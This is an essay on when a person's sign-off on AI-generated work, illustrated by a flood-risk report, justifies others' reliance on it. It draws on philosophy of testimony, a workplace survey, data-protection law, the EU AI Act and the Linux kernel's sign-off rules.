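Suppose the lender asks why the figure is 1 in 200, and the engineer replies that the software produced it. The philosopher John McDowell distinguishes a justification, which supports a claim, from an exculpation, which only clears the speaker of blame for making it. Sparrow and Flenady count a bare "the machine said so" as an attempt at exculpation. The engineer has explained how the number got into the report and implied that any error is not his fault, but he has given the lender no reason to think the number is right.

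"The AI said so" can introduce a justification if the engineer can add reasons for trusting the system. He might have run it on thirty rivers with long flood records and found that its estimates were close for twenty-eight of them, and that this river resembles those twenty-eight. He would then be citing the software as a nurse cites a thermometer she knows to be accurate. Sparrow and Flenady allow for this, saying that a legitimate justification would give reasons for relying on the machine. "The AI said so" is usually an exculpation because people tend to say it when they have no such reasons.

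Blaming a fault in the AI can also be a poor excuse. A hidden fault in well-tested software may excuse an engineer who used the software sensibly, but it hardly excuses one who signed a draft without examining it, because he chose to rely on the draft. Whether a court would accept the excuse is a separate question of legal liability.

### Whether taking responsibility is a reason to believe

On the assurance view, the engineer's guarantee itself helps to justify the buyer's belief. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that a speaker makes a statement a reason for belief by explicitly taking responsibility for its truth. The hearer then believes the speaker, rather than examining the statement and judging it probable.

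Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. In his example, a woman tells a man who seems to need the time that it is noon. If the man doesn't think this gives him even a weak reason to believe it is noon, he slights her. Someone who overheard the remark and ignored it would not necessarily slight her, because she didn't invite that person to trust her. Nor does the man slight her if he doubts only her watch, perhaps because he saw her knock it against a lamp-post. On Hinchman's analysis, a speaker who tells a hearer something intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe it simply by recognising that intention. Other information can defeat that reason.

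The speaker also takes a risk, because the hearer can complain that she misled him if she cannot give grounds when he asks for them. Hinchman points out that speakers sometimes avoid this risk by conveying a claim without letting the hearer take it as something they have told him. For example, an engineer who emails the draft to the buyer with the words "here is what the software came up with" passes on the figure without inviting her to trust him about the river. This is much harder to do when the document has his seal on it.

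Jennifer Lackey objects that a guarantee from an unreliable speaker gives the hearer no reason to believe what is said. As Nickel puts it, adding a verbal guarantee does not improve the hearer's position, because the speaker could be lying, careless or incompetent. The engineer who signed all 1,000 drafts unread gave every buyer a guarantee, and 10 percent of the reports were still wrong. Lackey also poses a dilemma for the assurance view. If only the personal relation between speaker and hearer matters, the view does not explain why the belief is likely to be true. If the view uses reliability to explain that, the personal relation seems to add nothing to the explanation.

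In *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt reconstructs Moran's reply in two parts. The speaker's assurance makes his words a reason to believe, and background conditions, including whether he was sincere and did the checking he should have done, determine whether that reason is good or bad. On this reading, the engineer who signed without reading did give buyers a reason to believe, but it was a bad one.

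Schmitt thinks this weakens the comparison with promising, which Moran uses for support. If someone promises to weed a garden, the owner has a good reason to rely on the promise even if it was thoughtless, because it still binds the person who made it, and that person can still go out and do the weeding. A thoughtless assurance about a river doesn't give the buyer a good reason to rely on it, because the engineer's obligation to her does nothing to make his figure true. It is also hard to see how a bad reason could help her decide whether to believe the report.

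Defenders of assurance usually appeal to trust at this point. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, accepts that speakers lie and say things they lack the authority to back up, and argues that hearers get reasons once we recognise that people trust what others tell them. Nickel also requires the speaker to be trustworthy and the hearer to have some grounds for expecting her to be. But then her trustworthiness seems to justify the belief, and the assurance looks superfluous.

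Nickel, drawing on Hinchman's later work, tries to show that assuring someone of a claim does more than give them evidence that you believe it. In the example, Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are safe to eat. A device that reads brain waves correctly shows him that Serena, who is trustworthy, believes they are. This may not settle the matter for Henrik, who recently had food poisoning and wants to be surer than Serena does. If Serena instead assures him that the leftovers are safe, she takes responsibility for the claim meeting his standard.

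An engineer's sign-off can work in the same way. A figure that covers only water from the river may be enough for his own purposes, but a buyer who plans to sleep in the basement also needs to know about water coming up through the drains. If he signs the report for house buyers, he undertakes that it is good enough for them, which neither the machine's draft nor his private opinion does. He can also be careless in giving this undertaking, so Lackey's objection applies here too. The assurance view explains what the engineer owes the buyer much better than it explains why she should believe him.

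An assurance can still be ordinary evidence, since a speaker who expects to be challenged has a motive to check the claim first. The evidence is weaker when a challenge is less likely. A buyer who knows no hydrology, for example, may never ask a question that the engineer can't answer.

### How much the endorser must know

Philosophers have proposed norms for when a person may assert something. According to the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defends, people should assert only what they know. A weaker norm requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim.

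Suppose the engineer checked everything carefully, but the river authority's gauge had been reading 20 centimetres low for years and nobody could have noticed. The true chance of a flood is therefore higher than 1 in 200. Under the knowledge norm, he should not have signed, because nobody can know something false, though he has an excellent excuse. Under the reasonable-belief norm, he did nothing wrong and only has to withdraw the figure once the fault is discovered. In practice, he would do the same checking beforehand under either norm.

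The difference matters more when an endorser relies on statistics. Suppose 98 percent of the system's reports are sound, and the engineer signs one unread on that basis. Defenders of the knowledge norm argue that someone holding a lottery ticket should not flatly state before the draw that it will lose, because she does not know that, however long the odds. By the same reasoning, the engineer should not assert that these houses face a 1 in 200 risk merely because the system is usually right. On the weaker norm, the answer depends on whether a high probability is enough to make an outright belief reasonable, which philosophers dispute. Under either norm, he could say that 98 percent of the system's reports are sound, if he has tested that. An endorser who cannot support a strong claim can often support a weaker one, and should sign that instead.

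Some of these norms allow a person to endorse a claim without believing it. Lackey imagines a schoolteacher who believes in creationism on religious grounds but recognises that the evidence favours evolution. She tells her pupils that humans evolved, and Lackey thinks she asserts this properly, because it would be reasonable for her to believe it. Her statement violates the knowledge norm, on the usual view that knowing something requires believing it. Nickel's account of assurance also allows endorsement without belief. Serena might privately doubt that the leftovers are fine and still rightly assure Henrik that they are, if she knows that they meet his standards.

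Will Fleisher argues in "Endorsement and Assertion" that researchers can properly assert a new theory before the evidence is strong enough for belief, if they endorse it. By endorsement he means an attitude of committed advocacy. This works in research because other researchers treat a new theory as something to test and argue about, but a house buyer reads a signed flood report as the answer to her question. So the engineer could not properly sign a figure just because he thought the hypothesis was worth investigating. He might properly sign one that he feels is too low, provided he has looked for the cause of the feeling and every check supports the figure.

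Endorsing without understanding is harder to defend. In another of Lackey's examples, an oncologist comes back from a day off and hears from a competent colleague that a patient has pancreatic cancer. She has no time to look at the scans or ask for the colleague's reasons, and she tells the patient the diagnosis. Lackey grants that the oncologist knows the diagnosis but thinks she is in no position to assert it, because patients expect a specialist to have assessed the evidence. If the diagnosis had come from an AI system instead of a colleague, the oncologist would be in the same position as many people who endorse AI outputs.

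Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that the oncologist breaks some other rule. *Knowledge and Assertion*, a critique of Lackey, observes that other norms may also govern what people assert. Its example is a psychiatrist who has learned over many sessions that a client is an alcoholic. Confidentiality forbids her to tell certain people, even though her evidence is good. Similarly, the oncologist might be entitled to assert the diagnosis and still fail in her professional duty to explain it. Whichever rule she breaks, she lets the patient down, because he will ask how far the cancer has spread and she cannot tell him.

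On Brandom's account, an endorser is bound by her commitment even if she doesn't understand it. Other people keep track of what she is committed to and work out what follows from her words, whether or not she can. But she needs to understand the commitment to meet it.

### Answering claim by claim

The endorser of a long document may understand some of its claims much better than others. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, proposes judging scholars who use AI one claim at a time. A contributor has "authorial warrant" for a claim if she can understand, justify and defend it. In practice, she must be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind it without treating the model's output as sufficient justification. Brandom expects nearly the same of any speaker.

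How much an author needs to do depends on what she delegated. In routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, the output does not ordinarily affect the substance of her judgment. In cognitive delegation, she uses the output to decide which claims, sources, methods or interpretations should count. Having a model list possible references is routine if the author assesses each one and does not treat the list as complete. It becomes cognitive if she relies on the list to determine what the relevant literature is. For the flood report, an engineer might ask the system to list every gauge within ten miles. If he instead lets it choose which gauge's record to use, he has to be able to defend the choice.

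Mirończuk permits authors to delegate cognitive work as long as they evaluate the result in a way that suits the task. For language editing, they compare versions to see whether the meaning has shifted. They check citations against the sources and test code against reference data. For an interpretation, they consider alternatives, and for a method, they need an account they could defend to a reviewer.

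The framing of the question is the hardest thing to check, because it determines what later counts as relevant evidence. If the AI system took "flooding" to mean flooding from the river, the engineer could verify every number in the draft and never think about rainwater running off the hill behind the houses.

Mirończuk does not require authors to be able to produce the delegated work from scratch. This standard is more lenient than the North Carolina engineering board's, which requires licensees to be able to reproduce the output without AI. It is stricter than a rule that only requires authors to disclose their use of AI, because an author can truthfully disclose it and still be unable to defend what the model wrote. Mirończuk suggests live questioning without the model as one way to check whether authors can defend the work, though nobody has yet tested how well this measures warrant.

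The claim-by-claim approach takes up an option that Neil Levy considered in 2025, which is to ask each author to answer only for her own contribution. As Mirończuk reports, Levy doubts that scientists generally answer for their papers as wholes. In a very large collaboration, for example, the person who calibrated the instrument may be unable to defend the statistics. Some journals refuse to list AI systems as authors on the ground that these systems cannot answer for a paper. Levy objects that many human authors could not either.

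Mirończuk thinks that AI systems would fail this test too, because they cannot understand, justify or defend a claim. The point about defending is too hasty, since chatbots routinely answer objections to what they have written. Mirończuk's other reason, that a model cannot bear responsibility, is a better reason to exclude them.

Someone who signs a machine draft without understanding it can take little comfort from Levy's point. In a well-run collaboration, each claim has a contributor who can defend it, though nobody can defend the whole paper. If an AI system wrote the section on groundwater and no human contributor understands it, nobody can defend that section. The flood engineer also differs from a co-author because he is the only person who signed and his readers will bring him every question.

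Checking claims one by one can also miss a fault in the whole. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, imagines an AI-written historical report in which every citation is genuine and every fact is correct. But its central causal judgment repeats an earlier historian's without weighing the contrary evidence in the original documents or explaining why it fits the present question. An endorser who had verified each sentence still could not defend the conclusion. Authorial warrant can deal with this case only if the conclusion counts as a separate claim with its own reasons.

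Jing also notes that people may go on using a text they have accepted when nobody can any longer state the reasons for it, answer objections, revise it or withdraw it. An endorser's commitment therefore lasts beyond the day of signing. If the river authority announces next year that its gauge was faulty, someone must be able to tell the buyers that they can no longer rely on the figure.

### Whether AI-written words can be the sender's testimony

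All this assumes that a person can make machine-written sentences her own by endorsing them. Contributors to an online forum have argued about whether she can. One said that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as its content, and want its author to stake some reputation on it, answer follow-up questions, and develop the idea in later writing. On this view, someone who posts AI-written text as her own gives readers no such thinking to engage with. Another added that this would be true even if language models had minds, because the text might then be the model's testimony but still not the sender's.

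Others replied that they mostly want to learn about the world, so they care whether a text is accurate, not who wrote it. Several pointed out that AI use ranges from asking a model for a single synonym to posting its answer whole, with many rounds of joint revision in between. One commenter compared two imaginary posts. The first is a 2,000-digit number that anybody can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture in arithmetic. The second is a collection of first-person accounts of wartime abuses, gathered by interviewing Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If an AI had produced both, the first would be as valuable as before, but the second would be worthless.

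This comparison suggests that endorsement can work for content the sender can check, such as a number or a calculation of flood risk. Once she has checked it, she can answer for it as fully as if she had written it. She can also say exactly what she did, for instance that a model wrote the summary and she compared it closely with the original. That statement is clearly her own testimony, whether or not the summary is.

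AI drafts sometimes describe what their supposed author saw or did. If nobody had that experience, a person's endorsement cannot make the description true. For example, if the flood report includes the sentence "I inspected the drain on 3 May" and the engineer did not go to the site, he makes a false statement about himself by signing it, however carefully he checks the hydrology.

### What colleagues expect of one another

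A survey at Microsoft gives some idea of what people outside philosophy think a sender takes on. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 employees and then invited 20,000 to take a survey over two weeks in July and August 2026. They received 2,146 responses and kept 1,534 after discarding those that were too incomplete, came in implausibly fast, or failed an attention check. An optional final question asked what respondents considered good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. The researchers approved a set of categories, had three language models apply it to every answer, and reviewed the results. They were able to classify 991 answers, each of which could fall into several categories.

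| What respondents expected of the sender | Number | Share of 991 |
|---|---|---|
| Read and verify the work before sending it | 630 | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to judge it and answer for it | 216 | 21.8% |
| Avoid leaving the recipient to do the checking or cutting | 187 | 18.9% |
| Challenge the model's answer instead of just accepting it | 165 | 16.6% |
| Disclose that AI was involved, and how much | 118 | 11.9% |
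| Keep a person accountable for the check, and fit the check to the stakes | 87 | 8.8% |
| State what they checked and what remains unresolved | 48 | 4.8% |

People answered in their own words, so some who did not mention disclosure may still want it. The 991 who answered were only about 5 percent of those invited, and people with strong feelings about careless colleagues were probably more likely to write something. All were at one technology company, where most respondents used AI several times a day. Even so, more than five times as many respondents mentioned checking as mentioned disclosure. Another 50 rejected the idea of special disclosure or reversed it, some arguing that not using AI was unprofessional.

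Many of the complaints fit the philosophers' distinctions. One respondent expected colleagues to be able to explain the parts he did not understand, and objected when they said they didn't know because the AI had generated it. They offered an exculpation when he had asked for a justification. Another described a colleague who used AI to summarise a document and then asked the document's author whether the summary was correct. Respondents also objected to colleagues who relied on a model's legal analysis to argue with a specialist in the specialist's own field. Such colleagues make claims with great confidence but can defend them only by citing the model.

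Fourteen respondents singled out labels asking the recipient to verify AI-generated content. One compared this to subcontracting the work. A sender who attaches such a label uses the kind of indirection Hinchman describes, since she passes the claims along but declines to be held to them. Seventeen respondents were happy to receive rough AI output if the sender was clear about its status. One gave the example of a sender who explains in a note that the attached work is a quick AI-built prototype, asks for opinions, and names what she will validate before the next version. She has not vouched for the prototype, but her colleagues can hold her to the checking she promised.

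## Who may endorse, and under what conditions

Whether a signature on a flood report gives a buyer reason to rely on it depends on who signed and what that person was able to do beforehand. Sparrow and Flenady think that a person can vouch for a machine if she is willing, suitably qualified and suitably placed. In most circumstances she also needs some way to tell whether the machine is working. The wider community must also judge that she is justified in vouching, and it can later reverse that judgment.

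### Standing that other people give

The condition about the community comes from Brandom, who thinks that a person's standing depends on recognition by others. A man has the status of a good chess player, for example, only if the people he regards as good players agree that he is one. Likewise, an engineer, however confident, is a qualified endorser only if his colleagues and clients give weight to his word and he accepts that they may challenge it. Sparrow and Flenady mention membership of a professional association and a history of sound judgement as typical sources of standing.

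Professional standing is somewhat circular. An engineer has it because other engineers consider his judgement sound, and their opinion counts because they have the same kind of standing. Every profession works like this to some extent, but it goes badly when the members share a mistake. If all the engineers in a county trust the same faulty software, they will confirm one another's reports, and a newcomer who doubts the software may look incompetent. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) cites Jennifer Lackey's similar worry that people who defer to authorities can get stuck in communities that trust the wrong ones.

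Sparrow and Flenady compare the community's judgement to judge-made law, which is Brandom's favourite model of how norms develop. A common-law judge who decides a case also settles what the rule is for similar cases. If she departs from earlier decisions, she must justify this to later judges, who can reject her decision if they find her reasons inadequate. Similarly, a profession that lets its members sign AI flood reports might accept this year that tests on thirty rivers are enough for an engineer to vouch for a system. After a bad winter it might decide that they were not, and engineers could then no longer sign on the basis of those tests.

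The comparison works better for standing than for truth, because judges can make something the law by consistently treating it as the law, but engineers cannot make a flood figure correct by agreeing on it. A profession can also revoke its approval of a system only if somebody notices that the system is failing. A losing party has a motive to appeal a bad ruling at once, whereas a flood figure that is far too low may go unnoticed for decades. Engineers therefore need to test such systems against past floods instead of waiting for complaints. If the profession withdraws its approval, a buyer who had already relied on a signed report may still have been justified in doing so, but she should reconsider once she learns of the withdrawal.

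A machine may not be legitimate to use even if it is reliable and its endorser is well qualified. Sparrow and Flenady's example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Suppose a police force uses the forecasts to justify arresting members of a minority that it has long over-policed. Experts can testify that the software is reliable, but that does not settle whether the force should keep using it. People also have to examine how the force justified its past treatment of the minority and what its policing is now meant to achieve. Part of the problem may be that the software reliably predicts recorded offences, not all offences committed. If officers patrol one district three times as heavily as another with the same amount of crime, they will record more offences there, and the software will then send them back to the same district.

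A statistician could properly endorse the forecasts as accurate about recorded offences but decline to endorse the arrests. It is less clear who should judge the arrests. Sparrow and Flenady want people who may rely on a system to be able to assess its use. The people police arrest do not rely on the forecasts, but they have the most to lose from them, so a community of users alone would be too small.

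### Questions to ask of a real sign-off

These conditions are too general to check against a particular signature. Someone deciding whether to rely on it can ask whether the endorser is competent and independent, had access to the evidence and enough time to review it, could have refused to sign, and can be held accountable for signing.

A competent endorser knows both the subject and where the system tends to fail. An excellent structural engineer may know little about rivers, and an experienced hydrologist may not realise that a particular model fills gaps in gauge records with plausible numbers. The simplest test is to ask for an explanation. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), allows maintainers to ask for more detail about machine-written code to make sure that the contributor fully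 understands how it works. An endorser probably lacks competence if he has to put every such question to the AI and read out its answer, or if he cannot name anything that would have led him to refuse to sign off.

Even a competent endorser can do little without something to check the output against. In *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine a senior engineer whose company uses AI to review code. She can check the system's factual claims against the documentation, but she can't look up its reasons for preferring one design to another, which might come from expert practice or from bad habits in old code. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a structured record of such reasoning, its evidence, the limits of its scope, and who has validated which parts.

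A model's written reasoning often differs from the process that produced its answer, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. This may not matter much for Alice, because a good argument for a design supports it no matter how the machine arrived at it. She is worse off with no argument at all, like an engineer who receives the finished flood report without the gauge records and can do little more than proofread it.

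Lack of time is usually the easiest problem to see. An engineer who signs sixty reports in a four-hour afternoon has four minutes for each, which is barely enough to read one and not enough to visit the river. If a firm produces ten times as many drafts with the same reviewers, they have 90 percent less time for each draft. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that maintainers waste too much time on unverified bug reports and untested fixes. It therefore requires an AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug to try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and state explicitly what it could not test. This reduces the maintainers' work, though they still have to decide whether to believe the test.

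An endorser must also be able to say no, because a signature that would have appeared on any draft is no evidence about this one. *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao's (2026) paper on artists who work with AI, argues that an artist is an author only if she can reject the system's default direction and take the work elsewhere. Having the final choice among outputs is not enough, because she might simply be picking from whatever the system offers. An endorser needs less control than that, since he can approve a report whose structure he would never have chosen. But he needs more than a form with the options "approve" and "approve with comments". If he thinks the survey missed a drain, he has to be able to stop the report until somebody has checked.

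Fear of punishment can stop reviewers from using their formal power to reject an output. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding an AI system. It also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have assessed its outputs. The ICO was right to include the second condition, because a high rate of agreement proves little. If 98 percent of drafts are sound, a perfect reviewer will reject only about one in fifty, which is hard to distinguish from a careless reviewer who rejects none, so it is better to look at what each reviewer checked.

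It is harder to ensure that the endorser is independent of whoever gains by approval. The developer pays for the flood report and has forty houses to sell, so the engineer has a reason to please the developer. If clients were forbidden to pay engineers, few reports would be signed. A more realistic minimum is that the engineer earns the same fee whether or not he signs. A buyer should worry if the developer dismissed an earlier engineer for refusing to sign, or if the engineer's firm pays a bonus for each completed report.

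The endorser also has to be available to answer for what he signed. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a person's claims carry authority only if he recognises that others are entitled to contest them. The buyer has nobody to question if the signature is from "the review team" or from a contractor who left on the day of filing.

### Endorsers who are less accurate than the machine

When an AI system is better at a task than the person who signs off on its answers, it is unclear how that person's competence makes their approval worth having. Suppose a lender wants to know only whether a site's annual flood risk is above 1 in 100. The AI system answers correctly for 95 percent of sites, and an engineer working alone does so for 85 percent. If the engineer replaced the system's answer with his own whenever they differed, the lender would get correct answers for only 85 percent of sites.

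One view, which Lange calls "AI preemptionism", is that the output of a recognised AI authority should replace a user's own reasons for or against a claim. Its main support is the track-record argument, which Lange credits to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. On this argument, if an authority is reliably better than you, you will be right most often by adopting its answer, and mixing in your own opinion can only make things worse.

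Lange rejects preemptionism because even a very accurate system can lack information that its user has, and the user may assume from its record that it has already taken everything into account. If the system gives no reasons, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of its diagnosis has no reasons left to work from. Lange also says that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. That is no longer true of chatbots, which express doubt and explain themselves at length, although a fluent explanation can make a mistake harder to notice.

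Lange defends a total evidence account instead. The user treats the output as a contributory reason, which means that she weighs it together with her other evidence. The machine's answer may weigh far more than her own opinion, so she normally defers to it. She should withhold or reconsider her deference on any of four grounds:

- the claim lies outside the area in which people have validated the system
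- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

Lange discusses what a user should believe, not what she may vouch for to others. But his account gives an engineer who is less accurate than the system something useful to do. The engineer can notice that the site is on a tidal estuary and that the tests covered only inland rivers. He can also find the blocked drain under the road, ask the system for a new estimate that accounts for it, and refuse to sign until he has one. Neither requires him to estimate flood risk better than the system does. His bare feeling that the answer is wrong counts for less, because he is not as reliable as the system.

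A preemptionist could accept the estuary example, since it concerns whether the system is an authority on this site at all. But Lange thinks the engineer should weigh the blocked drain against the output, while a strict preemptionist thinks he should set it aside. Lange seems right if the system had no information about the drain, but that is often hard to know, because the system may have picked up the effect of the blockage from old water levels. In the earlier example of 50 sites with altered drainage, an engineer who sent back every report would delay 30 sound ones to catch 20 bad ones, which is reasonable when people are about to buy houses.

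The engineer's own estimate can also help if he makes it before seeing the system's. If the two make errors independently, they will agree on about 81.5 percent of sites, and their shared answer will be right 99 percent of the time. Where they disagree, the system will still be right 77 percent of the time, so he should sign when they agree and investigate when they don't, rather than substitute his own answer. These figures depend heavily on independence. If both used the same faulty gauge, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

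The engineer can therefore endorse the finding based on the system's record and his own search for reasons to doubt it on this site. An office manager given the same draft would have no such basis if she could not recognise an estuary or a blocked drain as a problem. She could pass on the system's test results or promise that the firm would pay for errors, but she could not properly present the finding as one she had assessed.

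Lange hopes his account will also keep experts from losing their skills, because it requires them to stay alert for reasons to doubt the machine. This may be optimistic, since an engineer who finds such a reason in one report out of a hundred gets very little practice.

### Answering for what one could not check

Some people become endorsers without wanting to, an injustice that Sparrow and Flenady warn about. They argue that people want to rely on machines and so hold somebody responsible for the outputs, whether or not she is willing or able to vouch for them.

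The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for what happens to such people. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human operator protects the reputation of an automated system and its makers by absorbing the blame when the system fails, even though she had little control over it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Much of the blame fell on operators who had believed a control room light that suggested a relief valve was closed, when it had stuck open. The light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close.

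Suppose the engineer's employer gives him sixty AI drafts to sign in an afternoon, withholds the gauge records and fires anyone who falls behind. When a house floods, the employer points to his signature and fires him too. The signature helped the employer by giving the buyer someone else to blame, but it could not have done much to prevent the error because the engineer had no realistic way to find it.

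A person can fairly be held responsible for endorsing an output she could not check if she could have refused to sign. An engineer who signs off on an unchecked figure may have no way to discover that it is wrong, but he is to blame because he knows he has not checked it and tells the buyer otherwise. A licensed professional agrees in advance to answer for what he signs, in return for fees and the exclusive right to do certain work. It is fair to hold him to that if he understood what he was accepting and could have turned the work down without unreasonable hardship. A consultant with other clients can usually do so, but a clerk whose visa depends on the job may not be able to, even if her contract describes her as the "accountable reviewer".

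Accepting the role can also make it fair to require someone to pay for errors without making it fair to blame her. An insurer pays for floods it could not have predicted, and this seems fair because it agreed to the risk and set a premium. A firm could likewise agree to compensate buyers for every error in its AI reports, including those no engineer could have caught. But signing a form that says she is responsible does not make an employee careless. If she did all that her position allowed, the people who designed the position deserve the blame.

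### Rules on human involvement in decisions

Legislators have mostly approached these questions by asking when a decision about a person counts as automated. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule by adding an employee who clicks "approve". Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that lawyers had long wondered whether such light-touch involvement was enough to take a decision outside Article 22.

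SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when they decide on loans. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* that producing such a score could itself be an automated decision, even though SCHUFA did not refuse anybody a loan. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on a factual finding that banks drew "strongly" on the scores, and that a low one led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned that applicants could lose their right to meaningful information about the logic behind the score if Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to it.

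Cloisters, a set of barristers' chambers, reads the ruling as covering any decision that automated information significantly influences. That goes further than the facts of the case, in which applicants with low scores were almost always refused. It is unclear how the court would treat a bank whose staff carefully investigated every low score and still refused nearly all of those applicants, since the pattern of refusals would look the same even though the staff were really involved.

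There is no such doubt when nobody reviews the decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and a rule about informing people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that software deactivated drivers' accounts without human review from 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed.

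In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced Article 22 with a rule that treats a decision as solely automated unless it had "meaningful human involvement". The rule has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make many significant decisions solely by automated means, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Rubber-stamping a decision is not meaningful involvement, so an organisation that does this still has these duties.

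The Act does not define "meaningful", except to require anyone judging this to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular cases do or do not count. The Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had a chance to approve, refuse or affect them. On a literal reading, giving someone that chance would be enough to avoid the label, even if they never used it.

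Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* summarises earlier advice from the ICO and its European counterpart that reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and any additional factors, and have the authority and competence to challenge the result. The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) adds that the involvement has to come at the right point. An organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily put its reviewer at the wrong stage. For example, an employer may have a manager carefully interview every shortlisted candidate after software has rejected everyone else, which leaves the manager with no part in the rejections.

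In practice, organisations seem to fall well short of these conditions. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's new guidance was still forthcoming on 13 November 2026, according to its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

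Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the temptation to rely on it too much, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometrics, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

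None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that already fall under EU safety law.

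Article 22, its UK replacement and Article 14 deal more explicitly with human involvement or the power to override than with the reviewer's time and independence. None of them sets a minimum time for a review or requires the reviewer to be independent of whoever gains by approval. A company could comply with Article 14 by training its overseers well and giving them a working stop button, even if it paid them by the case.

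### The Linux kernel's sign-off

Linux developers have a rule about who may sign off on a change to the kernel. Every change carries a "Signed-off-by" line in which a contributor certifies the *Developer's Certificate of Origin*. The certificate was a response to lawsuits in the early 2000s in which SCO Group alleged that Linux contained its code without permission. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* explains that the kernel's maintainers wanted contributors to vouch that they had the right to submit their code, and a record of who had submitted what.

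AI agents must not add the "Signed-off-by" line to Linux kernel contributions, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a meeting in late 2025, where maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable. A person who signs the DCO certifies that she has the right to submit the code, not that it works. But the kernel documentation also requires anyone who submits AI-written code to review all of it, make sure that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

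The kernel's guidelines also expect contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they cannot, they should not submit it, and maintainers may reject it without a detailed review. This is a fairly good defence against moral crumple zones, because a contributor who does not understand a change can usually hold it back, although an employee whose manager wants it in the next release has less freedom to do so. The maintainer's power to refuse matters a great deal because the submitter wants her change included and so is seldom independent.

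Disclosing AI use is separate from signing off. The Linux 7.0 rules asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI model they had used. In July 2026, Corbet (*coding-assistants*, 2026) put forward another developer's proposal to shorten this to "LLM", so that software companies would not get free advertising. He was nervous about applying it because he did not think setting such a policy was his role, and he wanted to feel that there was a consensus behind it. At least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before accepting changes.

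## How judging correctness passes from machine to person

An engineer with the right skills, enough time and the power to refuse still has to find out whether the flood report is correct. The AI system can help by rereading its draft, rerunning the calculation and estimating how likely the draft is to be correct. But the results of these checks are also machine outputs, and the engineer needs a reason to believe them too. At some point a person has to take over judging the output, and that person needs grounds for calling it correct.

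That person usually accepts responsibility at the same time, but as Jülich argues, grounds do not supply responsibility and responsibility does not supply grounds.

### Certificates

Jülich's main example is a citizen who asks a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. He thinks the chatbot may answer yes or no only if it can produce a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. The certificate has to show the evidence, how the system divided the claim into parts, and the standard it applied. Suppose the standard counts corruption as serious only above $500,000. The citizen may accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms and still ask why that is the threshold. The certificate shows her the threshold, but the institutions that set it have to defend it.

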